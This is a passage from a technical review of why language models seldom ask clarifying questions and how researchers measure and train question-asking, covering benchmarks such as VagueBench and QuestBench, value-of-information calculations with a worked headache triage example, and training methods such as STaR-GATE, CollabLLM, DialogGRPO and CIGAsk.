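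This argument holds only if raters compare single replies and prefer answers to useful questions, and if training on their preferences makes models ask less. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes comparing single replies as standard practice and presents the rest of the argument as speculation.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about preferences from UltraFeedback, a large set of rated replies used in training. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but the data are synthetic, and the count included every kind of question, even polite offers of more help. Replies with questions may also have been worse for other reasons. The result therefore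 doesn't establish that human raters would reject a useful clarifying question.

Shaikh and colleagues also had models write the supporter's next message in conversations where one person gave another emotional support. Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 11%. To test the effect of training, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example conversations and then to produce preferred replies. Imitation did not change how closely the model's choices of when to ask or acknowledge matched those of human supporters, but preference training made the match worse. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages after imitation to 16% after preference training.

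The results for clarifying questions are less clear. Shaikh and colleagues separately counted questions that check what the other person meant. These made up 3.05% of human supporters' messages, 0.47% of the model's after imitation and 0.93% after preference training. The last two figures are too small and uncertain to indicate a real increase, but they don't show the predicted decrease either. Before preference training, the model already asked far fewer of these questions than people did, so the ratings cannot be the whole cause. The examples it imitated may be another cause, since only 11.83% of them contained any question from the assistant.

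Zhang, Knox and Choi rated a model's questions by the answers they led to. A simulated user answered each question, the model replied again, and the question got a high rating if that final reply gave the user the intended answer. Training three small models this way raised their answer scores by 5.0 to 6.9 points out of 100. Training them instead on the scores of an existing rating model, which had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, changed their answer scores by between −0.6 and +2.4 points.

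This is good evidence that single-reply ratings are a poor way to distinguish useful questions from useless ones. But every reply in the comparison was a question, so it does not test whether raters prefer answers to questions. The reward argument is plausible, and preference training does seem to reduce follow-up questions, but there is little direct evidence for the argument's central claim about human raters.

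Training that rewards only correct final answers could also discourage asking. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered roughly 60% to 70% of the cases in *MediQ*, a medical question-asking test, from the incomplete opening description. On those cases, a model rewarded only for the final answer would gain nothing by asking first.

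### Noticing that something is missing

A model might also fail to ask because it has not detected that anything is missing. Qwen3.5-27B's behaviour on VagueBench fits this explanation, since missing information barely changed how often it asked a question. It asked on 1.6% of complete queries, 1.6% of those with an unclear task and 2.0% of those with few details.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the model an instruction that encouraged questions. Its rate of asking rose to 42.8% for complete queries, 38.4% for unclear tasks and 47.2% for the vaguest queries. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model had a suppressed ability to ask. The increase does show that the model can ask when encouraged, but it asked people who had supplied everything about as often as people who had not.

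Other models can recognise missing information, at least when someone directs them to look for it. Su and Cardie asked their ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Most identified often 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, although they had asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases. But they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 instead missed most of the ambiguous questions, recognising only 15% to 27% of them. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made models even less likely to ask, perhaps because the passages made a question look answerable without settling what the user meant.

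A model that recognises missing information when asked about it may not check for it when writing an ordinary answer. To look for signs that models detect such gaps internally, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise questions that lacked necessary information. On mathematics problems from datasets the probes had not seen, they scored between 0.77 and 0.97. The score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen incomplete problem as more likely to be incomplete than a randomly chosen complete one, so guessing would score 0.5.

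The probes did less well in conversations. Those trained on single questions could not detect when a conversation had supplied enough information, and those retrained on conversations did no better than a classifier based only on which words appeared. Even so, when a system used a probe to decide when to ask, its task success was within 0.08 of what it would have been with perfect information about when something was missing. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining loss came from how models used the clarification they received. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the signal, but it suggests that failure to detect gaps is only part of the problem.

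*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) distinguishes detecting missing information from acting on it. A Qwen reasoning model trained to decline unanswerable questions detected missing information in 77.8% of them but declined only 63.6%. If it declined only when it had detected the gap, it failed to detect the gap in 22.2% of the questions and detected it but answered anyway in 14.2%. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the corresponding figures were 35.3% and 12.0%. Both failures are common, but failing to detect the gap was the more common one in these two models.

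### Choosing the question

A model that notices it lacks information still has to work out what to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested this ability in *QuestBench*, using problems with exactly one missing fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many are left. It should ask how many she had at the start, not how many she ate, because the problem already gives that number.

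Each problem in *QuestBench* has a set of variables, some known values, rules connecting the variables, and a target to work out. The problem is underspecified if the known values and rules do not determine the target. The model must choose, from a list of possible questions, one whose answer would determine the target. Besides school mathematics, the benchmark includes logic puzzles about a person's traits and planning problems about stacking blocks.

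| Model | School mathematics | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 30% | 8% |

The mathematics problems average 3.5 variables, compared with 38 in the logic puzzles and 46 in the planning problems. But when the researchers kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, its accuracy at choosing the question barely changed, so the difficulty of solving the puzzles does not explain the low scores on logic. On planning problems, the same restriction raised accuracy by a few points for most of the stronger models.

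Li, Kim and Wang also mixed complete and incomplete problems and told models to reply "not sure" when information was missing. In the planning set, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Detecting incomplete problems correlated only weakly with identifying the missing fact (between 0.09 and 0.29), so improving one ability may do little for the other.

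These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have almost mastered the simplest mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues therefore made harder versions with up to four facts missing, and added medical problems based on the decision trees in clinical guidelines. The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models, recognised that they needed more information but underestimated how much. In logic puzzles with two missing facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking too early, and telling them the correct number of missing facts helped only slightly. The models solved the logic puzzles when given all the facts, so their errors came from failing to ask for what was missing.

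In the medical problems, an early finding can determine which question matters next. Asking questions in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every fact. A model taking a history could therefore misdiagnose a patient even after asking all the necessary questions.

Models may fail on problems like these because it is hard to choose which question to ask. That is a poor explanation for failures on "Palo Alto Japanese food", since GPT-5.4 can surely ask about location or price without searching through dozens of variables. Choosing a question is harder when a patient has vague symptoms, because the model may need several facts and the best question depends on the previous reply.

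Models that are told to ask also differ in how much they ask. *LHAW* (2026) tests software agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions and lets them question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Another language model made these judgements. Across all models, asking too little was more common in failed tasks (48%) than overall (26%), though harder tasks may have caused both the poor questioning and the failures.

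### Product choices and published guidance

A company might prefer quick answers because users expect them, and could tell its chatbot not to ask many questions. Such instructions cannot explain the VagueBench results, because Zhang and colleagues used the commercial models through developer interfaces and told them only "You are a helpful assistant." If the companies wanted quick answers, they must have trained the models to give them, which makes this explanation hard to separate from the reward argument.

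How often an agent asks for clarification depends partly on the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran models in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and pass messages to and from the user, and found that the rate of asking varied substantially between them. The task success rate with one harness, NullClaw, was 2.3 percentage points lower than with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After adding the estimated benefit of clarification, NullClaw was 6.4 points ahead. Tests of a model without its harness may therefore be a poor guide to how often a finished product asks.

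In the first version of its Model Spec, a 2024 document describing intended behaviour, OpenAI instructed its models to ask rather than guess when a live user's request was notably unclear. The default was not to ask when a program rather than a person would receive the reply. GPT-5.4's results suggest that written guidance alone does not make models ask much, although "notably unclear" leaves room for interpretation.

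OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of health conversations released in 2025, also measures whether models ask questions. Doctors wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and a language model checks replies against them. One of the benchmark's seven themes, context seeking, covers conversations in which the model should recognise that important information is missing and ask for it. HealthBench grades single replies, like the ratings in the reward argument, but a grader with a doctor's criteria can credit a question that an ordinary rater might consider unhelpful. The context-seeking score measures whether the model asks for the right things, but not whether a patient could answer or whether the final advice would improve.

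A high success rate can also hide poor questioning. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on what they achieve and on how efficiently they ask. Llama 4 Scout usually worked out what the user wanted, but scored lower overall because its conversations were longer than necessary.

### When questions annoy people

Developers can reasonably defend models that seldom ask, because people dislike unnecessary questions. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, cite earlier research to argue that such questions interrupt the conversation and make it less pleasant. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that asks many questions may lead people to disclose sensitive information it does not need.

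Simply telling models to ask more questions can produce this kind of behaviour. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, it asked follow-ups in 42% of its messages, 1.5 times as often as the human supporters. The VagueBench figures suggest that many of the extra questions might be unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 people consult Qwen3.5-27B with the instruction that encouraged questions, half with complete requests and half with very vague ones. At the measured rates, the model would question 236 of the people with vague requests and 214 of those with complete ones.

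Asking less could avoid those 214 interruptions, but the model would then have to guess what most vague requests mean. After training on when and what to ask, the same model asked questions about 5.2% of complete requests and 91.2% of the vaguest ones. However, its simulated users never lost patience or refused to reply.

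## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

To decide whether to ask a question or answer right away, a model needs to estimate how much the question would help. *Expected information gain* measures how much a question is likely to reduce uncertainty, while the *value of information* measures how much it is likely to improve a decision. The two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Statisticians and decision theorists developed both in the 1950s and 1960s.

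### The two formulas

Expected information gain = H(Y) − E[H(Y | answer)]

Y is whatever the model has to infer, such as the cause of a headache. H(Y) is its *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It equals the sum of each possible cause's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. The unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Y | answer) is the entropy that remains after a particular answer, and E is the average of that remaining entropy over all possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

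Value of information = E[max over a of E[U(a, Y) | answer]] − max over a of E[U(a, Y)]

Here a is an action, such as staying at home, and U(a, Y) is its *utility*, meaning how good the outcome is if the person takes action a and the true cause is Y. The second half of the formula is the highest average utility of any action under the model's current probabilities, which is the best the person can expect without a question. The first half finds the same maximum after each possible answer, using the updated probabilities, and then averages over the answers.

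If the probabilities are right, the value of information is never negative, because the person can always ignore the answer. But a question is worth asking only if its value exceeds its cost.

### A worked example

Suppose 0.5% of people who write only that they have a bad headache have a brain haemorrhage. Someone who sends this message can stay at home or go to an emergency department. Missing a haemorrhage causes 1,000 units of harm, a needless emergency visit causes 10, and the right choice causes none. These numbers are illustrative.

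If the model asks nothing, the average loss is 5 for staying at home (0.005 × 1,000) and 9.95 for going to hospital (0.995 × 10), so staying at home is better. The model could ask whether the pain peaked within a minute. Suppose 90% of people with a haemorrhage would say yes, as would 5% of everyone else. A yes raises the probability of a haemorrhage to 8.3%, so going to hospital is better, while a no lowers it to about 0.05% and staying at home remains better.

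The table applies this to 20,000 people, of whom 100 have a haemorrhage.

| Policy | Haemorrhages missed | Needless visits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays at home | 100 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Everyone goes to hospital | 0 | 19,900 | 9.95 |
| Ask, and send those who say yes | 10 | 995 | 1.0 |
| The same, but only half of those with a haemorrhage say yes | 50 | 995 | 3.0 |

Asking the question cuts the average loss from 5 to about 1. That reduction of about 4 equals two fifths of the loss from a needless trip to hospital, and typing a one-word answer is surely less trouble than that. But if laypeople with a haemorrhage say yes only half the time, perhaps because they misunderstand "peaked", the question cuts the loss by only about 2, and clearer wording could double that benefit.

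Now suppose that the other 99.5% of people are split equally between migraine and tension headache. A second question separates these two perfectly but gives no information about haemorrhage. It provides 0.995 bits of information, about 59 times as much as the 0.017 bits from the question about timing. But the question has no value if the advice for both conditions is to rest at home and take a painkiller. It would have some value if the person were choosing between treatments that each work for only one of the conditions.

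*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that information has no positive value if it doesn't change the model's beliefs, its permitted actions, or the quality of its later actions. A question may still be worth asking to be polite or to build a relationship.

The value of the question about timing also depends on the starting probability. With these costs, going to hospital is better once the probability of a haemorrhage exceeds about 1%. The answer can change the decision only if the starting probability is between 0.056%, or about 1 in 1,800, and 8.7%. Below that range, even a yes leaves the probability under 1%. Above it, the probability stays over 1% even after a no, so the model should send the person to hospital without asking.

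The result is just as sensitive to the harm assigned to each mistake. If a missed haemorrhage were scored at 100 instead of 1,000, staying at home would be the better choice even after a yes, so the question would have no value. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each mistake is, and a patient and a health service may disagree.

A question about this headache can be worth at most 5, because perfect knowledge would reduce the loss from 5 to zero. This limit is the *expected regret* of acting now. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask for clarification rather than act. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses regret to grade language models. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, a model has to make a plan from incomplete records and can question someone who knows the missing facts. Each decision is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a program can calculate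 how much worse the decision would be without each fact, and no human has to judge which questions were worth asking.

### Alternatives to asking

A *conditional answer* gives different advice for different cases, such as "If it came on suddenly, go to an emergency department now; otherwise, rest and take a painkiller." If people apply the condition as accurately as they would have answered the question, the average loss is the same as if the model had asked. Conditional advice also reaches people who would not have replied to a question. If a fifth of people left the conversation and stayed at home when the model asked about timing, the question's value would fall from 4.0 to 3.2.

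Conditional answers work best when there are only one or two conditions, the person can check them, and all the advice is safe to read. More conditions make them unwieldy, since three yes-or-no facts can require eight versions of the advice. A question is better when several facts interact or when the next question depends on the last answer. For the headache, the model could give the warning first and then ask, so that someone who never replies still sees the warning.

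A *stated assumption* is shorter. The model states what it is assuming, for example that a restaurant is for two people on a moderate budget, and then answers. Wen and colleagues distinguish research agents that do this from those that ask first and those that give no indication that information is missing. Stating an assumption makes sense when one interpretation is much more likely than the others, a mistake would do little harm, and the person would notice it.

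Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested when it is better to act first and accept a correction. Their system, REVOIR, compares the expected value of asking with the expected value of answering immediately, including what it would learn if the user objected. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR with a small Llama model asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall than the other methods, even counting the corrections.

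Stating an assumption and letting the user correct it works for requests about what people want, because they can tell when an answer doesn't give them that. The simulated user in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) checks each final answer against a list of preferences and points out any violations. A patient has no such list for checking a diagnosis. A patient told "I'm assuming this came on gradually" may not realise that the assumption matters, and one who stays at home with a haemorrhage may never send a correction.

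The model can also *abstain*, or decline to answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to ask only if a question has at least two plausible readings with different answers, and the model can reliably give each answer. If it cannot give a reliable answer under any reading, it should abstain, since clarification would not help. Abstention is right when the missing fact can come only from a scan or a laboratory test. But if abstaining leaves the person with the headache at home, the expected loss is still 5, so the model should also say where to get help.

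People seem to accept an assistant asking, confirming a guess or hedging when it is unsure what the user likes. The evidence comes from *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), in which speakers of five languages chose between possible replies. The study concerned personal preferences, so it does not show what patients would accept when the stakes are high.

### Choosing questions during a conversation

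Several methods have a language model estimate these quantities before each reply. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The model starts with a set of possible diagnoses and proposes several questions. For each question, it works out which diagnoses fit a yes and which fit a no, then simulates follow-up questions up to three steps ahead. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain over the whole tree of possible conversations.

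The method treats all the diagnoses as equally likely and each answer as completely ruling some of them out. The gain from a yes-or-no question then depends only on how evenly it divides the list, with an even split gaining the most. Suppose the list has five conditions, one of them a haemorrhage. A question that singles out the haemorrhage provides 0.72 bits. One that separates two of the conditions from the other three provides 0.97 bits, so it scores higher no matter how dangerous the haemorrhage is.

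On 500 medical dialogues covering 15 diseases, the method raised GPT-4's success rate over ordinary prompting from 72.3% to 88.0% when it had the list of diseases, and from 45.7% to 67.4% when it did not. On a smaller set with five diseases, the list helped far more than the method. GPT-4 scored 44.2% with neither, 49.1% with the method alone and 91.3% with the list alone. GPT-4 also played the patient. Across the two sets, the full method averaged 92.5% and used about 9,200 tokens (pieces of text), while a version that explored fewer branches averaged 88.4% and used about 4,700.

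Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, allow for unreliable answers. At each turn, the model:

1. lists possible answers to the whole problem and removes any that conflict with what the user has said;
2. proposes a varied set of multiple-choice questions;
3. estimates how someone would reply to each question if each remaining possibility were true;
4. asks the question with the highest expected information gain, and adds the reply to the history.

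The third step uses a second form of the same formula: the uncertainty about the reply minus the uncertainty about it that would remain if the truth were known. In 20 Questions, where the model has to identify a person or thing, it may have no idea whether someone prefers thrash metal to death metal. But the model would still be unsure if it knew who the person was, so the question reveals almost nothing. A medical question is similarly uninformative if patients with the same condition answer it inconsistently.

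The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answer in 20 Questions. In the second row, the model chose from BED-LLM's candidate questions by its own judgement. In the third, it chose the question that divided the remaining possibilities most evenly.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model picks a candidate question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
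| Most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The extra calculation is slow. With a Qwen model, BED-LLM took 2 hours 29 minutes for the 100 animals, compared with 26 minutes for ordinary prompting.

Both methods pursue information for its own sake. The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the value of each question, subtracts a fixed penalty, and stops when no question is worth asking. The main test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing one of 15 diseases, worth 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, while the best alternative scored 3.65 even after the researchers tuned it for that penalty. Across all tests, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

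In one of the exceptions, with a penalty of 0.20 per question, the method scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method would have asked only questions whose expected benefit outweighed the penalty, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The scoring also treated every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, so the question that separates migraine from tension headache would have counted as valuable even though the advice is the same for both.

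REVOIR, which also estimates value, offers the clearest comparison with methods that aim only to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two such methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied about half of the user's hidden preferences, nearly the same share as a system that always asked, with about one eleventh as many questions. By contrast, when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues only raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, the model asked very few questions and its answers improved little.

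REVOIR and Dong's method both look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue a question whose answer is useless by itself but reveals what to ask next. This often happens when a doctor takes a history.

*CLAIM*, the system by Yang and colleagues, avoids the delay by doing the calculation in advance. Five different language models answer the same query, and software groups their answers by meaning. High entropy across the groups suggests that the query needs clarification. Another model also judges whether the query is complete, and a further model settles any disagreement, which arose for 52% of the training queries. The system then proposes three clarifying questions, simulates a reply to each, has the five models answer again, and keeps the question that most reduces their disagreement.

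This takes up to 25 model calls per query and about 5.7 million tokens per 1,000 examples. Yang and colleagues use the examples to train a single small model that needs only one ordinary call per query. Other researchers, including Li, Wu and Meng (2026) in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use information gain as a reward during training.

### When the model's probabilities are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that their probabilities come from the language model, which may be wrong about what the person has not told it. A model that has learned from complete case descriptions might treat silence about a sudden onset as evidence that the headache came on slowly. In the worked example, this would lower its estimate of the risk from 0.5% to about 0.05%, just low enough that even a yes would not change the decision. It would then calculate that the question is worth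 nothing, when it is really worth 4.

The developers of these methods report related problems. When Choudhury and colleagues had a model name possible answers 200 times, it kept returning to a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after learning that the person was male. Dong and colleagues found that models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a more direct test, which removes some of the clinical information from exam questions, or leaves out the correct option, and compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy.

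A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question may not reveal its uncertainty. On one benchmark of vague instructions, 88% of requests needed clarification. When Yang and colleagues sampled several answers from one model and checked whether they disagreed, this flagged only 34%. Using five different models raised the figure to 73%, but on another benchmark the same approach flagged 78% when only 62% needed clarification. Different models can also miss the same thing. If all five answer the vague headache message with "probably migraine", the entropy of their answers is zero even though the most important fact is missing.

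Choudhury and colleagues deal with overconfidence by ignoring the model's probabilities and treating every remaining possibility as equally likely. That is reasonable in a guessing game with a mix of common and obscure answers, but in medicine it would ignore that some conditions are much rarer than others. If a haemorrhage were one of five possibilities, this method would assign it a probability of 20%, well above the 8.7% at which the model should stop asking and send everyone to hospital.

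For well-studied complaints, developers could instead use probabilities from clinical studies, or require the model to ask the questions in an established checklist such as the Ottawa SAH Rule. But the figures might not apply to chatbot users. Most studies of sudden headaches involve patients who have gone to hospital, among whom haemorrhages are probably more common than among people typing at home. Also, doctors ask the questions in those studies and can rephrase any that a patient misunderstands.

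## Training models to ask

Calculating the value of each question during a conversation is slow, and the result depends on probabilities the model may have wrong. Researchers can instead train a model on conversations in which they know what the user left out. They take a complete request or a known answer, hide part of it from the model, and have a simulated user supply that part if the model asks. They can then score each question by what happened after it.

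### Learning from its own best questions

A model that rarely asks questions produces few good ones to learn from. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, got around this by having a model ask many questions and training it on the best. They paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented people, each described in a short biography. The model in training, Mistral 7B, saw only the request. Each round had five steps:

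1. GPT-4, which saw both the request and the biography, wrote an ideal reply for that person.
2. Mistral held ten conversations about the request, with up to three questions each, while a larger model played the person.
3. The researchers kept the conversation after which the original Mistral gave the ideal reply the highest probability.
4. Mistral wrote a final reply based on that conversation, and the researchers trained the original model on both the questions and the reply.
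5. The newly trained model began the next round with different requests and people.

A question therefore counts as useful if its answer makes the ideal reply easier to predict, so this measure is only as sensible as the ideal reply. Zara, one of the invented people, is an astrophysicist about to have a job interview. GPT-4's ideal reply to her mentions the mysterious letters she has been receiving and her love of sailing. A question about her hobbies would probably score well, although they have little to do with the interview.

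After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks, where 50% would mean no improvement. When the original model wrote the replies using the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of the comparisons, which suggests that better questions explain only part of the improvement and that much of it came from learning to use the answers. Training on questions alone made the model lose its ability to reply, and it kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal replies taught it to state personal details that it had not been given.

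The researchers chose the length of each conversation at random, so the model never had to decide whether a request needed a question.

### Deciding whether to ask

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models to decide whether to ask a clarifying question or answer directly. Their method rates a question by the answer it leads to, so it can also compare questions with direct answers. They used a dataset in which several people had answered the same factual question, and treated each answer as the one a simulated user wanted. A model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each candidate's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted, either immediately or after replying to the question.

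Suppose four people ask a question about football, and two of them mean soccer. Answering about soccer right away satisfies only those two, but first asking which sport they mean can satisfy all four. If all four mean soccer, either response can satisfy everyone, and the direct answer wins because it saves the user a message. Training made the model more likely to give the winning response in each comparison.

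The version based on Llama 2 asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3 out of 100. A model that always answered directly scored about 21, and one that always asked scored 32.8. When the researchers kept the 56% rate but chose at random when to ask, the score was 23.4, so the model had learned only a little about when to ask. It also gained about a quarter of the benefit of always asking while asking more than half the time, so its questions were probably less useful than those of the model that always asked.

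Some of the benefit of asking may come from how the user was simulated. Always asking raised the score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with a single recorded answer, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user had access to the intended answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it.

### Looking several messages ahead

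One reply can settle which sport someone means, but helping someone write a document takes many. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) scored each possible reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Each continuation's score was its success at the task plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. They averaged the scores of several continuations for each reply and trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour the replies with the highest averages.

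In one case, the user wanted code to split a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. A language model that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness scored this higher than a reply asking how the user wanted the text split. The look-ahead score was higher for the question, because the conversation that followed led to correct code. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between the benefit and the computation required.

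They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the same model with an instruction to ask questions. The absolute gains are smaller. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of working code from 11.0% to 13.0%. On questions about short passages, a type of task it had not practised, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

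Wu and colleagues then tested the model with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users finished 10.4% sooner than those with the untrained model. Users of the model that was only instructed to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it repeated the same questions "over and over". A user of the trained model also said it had asked for information they had already given.

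Participants had to exchange at least eight rounds of messages with the assistant, so the study could not show whether people would have abandoned a model that asked questions. They also rated their own documents, so higher ratings may partly mean that they enjoyed the conversation more.

### Giving each question its own score

In one conversation, a model may ask one question that elicits the decisive fact and two that waste the user's time. If the only score comes at the end, all three get equal credit. Simulating how the conversation would continue after every reply avoids this, but doing so throughout training takes a lot of compute.

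DialogGRPO, which Zhang and colleagues developed alongside their VagueBench test, maps out the possible conversations beforehand. GRPO is a common training method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Here the attempts are alternative questions at the same point in a conversation, and the training works as follows:

1. GLM-5.1, a strong model that can see which facts are missing from a request, proposes several questions. A simulated user answers each of them.
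2. The set of facts obtained so far defines the *state* of the conversation. GLM-5.1 proposes more questions from each new state until the model would know enough to answer. Conversations that have obtained the same facts in a different order merge into one state, which turns the branching conversations into a graph.
3. Each question earns an immediate gain, which is the number of new facts it obtained, up to a limit, multiplied by a fixed weight.
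4. It also earns a lookahead value. The program samples several paths onward through the graph and averages their results. A path's result is how well the final answer would cover the complete request, minus a penalty for each question asked.
5. A question that obtains nothing gets the average lookahead value at that state, minus the penalty for one question.
6. The program subtracts the average reward at that state from each question's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the question's *advantage*.
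7. The model trains on all the questions, each with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage.

Comparing questions within the same state scores each one relative to what could have been obtained there. A question that obtains one fact scores poorly if another would have obtained three, but well if only one fact was missing. All the conversations already exist, so no simulated user has to run during training.

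The table compares the untrained Qwen3.5-27B with two trained versions. One learned only by imitating the highest-scoring conversations in the graph, and the other was trained with the full method. Coverage is VagueBench's score for how well the final answer matches the complete request.

| Version | Asked, complete request | Asked, unclear task | Asked, vaguest request | Coverage, complete | Coverage, unclear task | Coverage, vaguest |
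|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Imitation | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, and weighting the questions by advantage added a little more. In a separate test of the two parts of the reward, removing the lookahead value lowered coverage by 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the immediate gain mostly reduced the number of facts the model obtained per question.

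Not all of the rise in coverage came from asking. On complete requests, coverage rose by 0.16 even though the trained model asked about only 5.2% of them, so it must also have learned to write answers that address more of what the user wanted. Coverage rose about as much, by 0.15, on requests with an unclear task, although the model asked about nearly all of them. The gain was clearly larger only on the vaguest requests, at 0.29.

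A comparison with CollabLLM gives a similar result. Zhang and colleagues applied DialogGRPO to Llama-3.1-8B, the model CollabLLM uses. The resulting model asked questions on 76.6% of requests with an unclear task, compared with 3.2% for CollabLLM, but its coverage was only 0.02 higher. On the vaguest requests its coverage was 0.12 higher, so asking helped mainly when a lot of information was missing.

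Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's restraint in asking questions when a request is complete to the comparison within each state, because no question stands out when all of them would gain little. But subtracting the average removes information about how useful asking is at that state. If every question is equally useless, each has an advantage of zero, the same as an average question at a state where asking is essential. The imitation version was almost as restrained, so the restraint more likely comes from examples in the training conversations of when to stop and answer.

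The reward also counts facts whether or not they matter. In one of the published conversations, a user asks about "short-term stocks for next Monday". The model asks whether the user wants recommendations or analysis, how much risk is acceptable, and whether the user is a private investor. After three replies, it suggests leading companies in popular sectors and says that compliance rules prevent it from naming any stocks, which it could have said before asking any questions.

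The habit of asking carries over only partly to other kinds of questions. On ambiguous factual questions from another dataset, the trained Qwen model asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model trained the same way reached 34.4%.

### Measuring what the reply adds

CIGAsk, a method by Li, Wu and Meng, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps the model reach the right answer. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training calculates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and again without it. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is zero if the reply makes no difference and negative if the reply makes the correct answer less likely.

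The full reward has three parts:

- a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one;
- 0.3 times the logarithm, for each question the model asks;
- a bonus of 0.30 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.30 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one.

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the financial table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the answer is 73,260. Suppose the frozen model gives this answer a probability of 30% without the user's reply and 90% after learning the year. The natural logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 is 1.10, and 0.3 times that is 0.33. The table shows the reward for four ways of handling the request.

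| What the model does | Final answer | Decision to ask | Value of the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once with the wrong figure | 0 | −0.30 | none | −0.30 |
| Answers at once and happens to be right | 1 | −0.30 | none | 0.70 |
| Asks for "more context", learns nothing and answers wrongly | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Asks which period the user means and answers correctly | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.63 |

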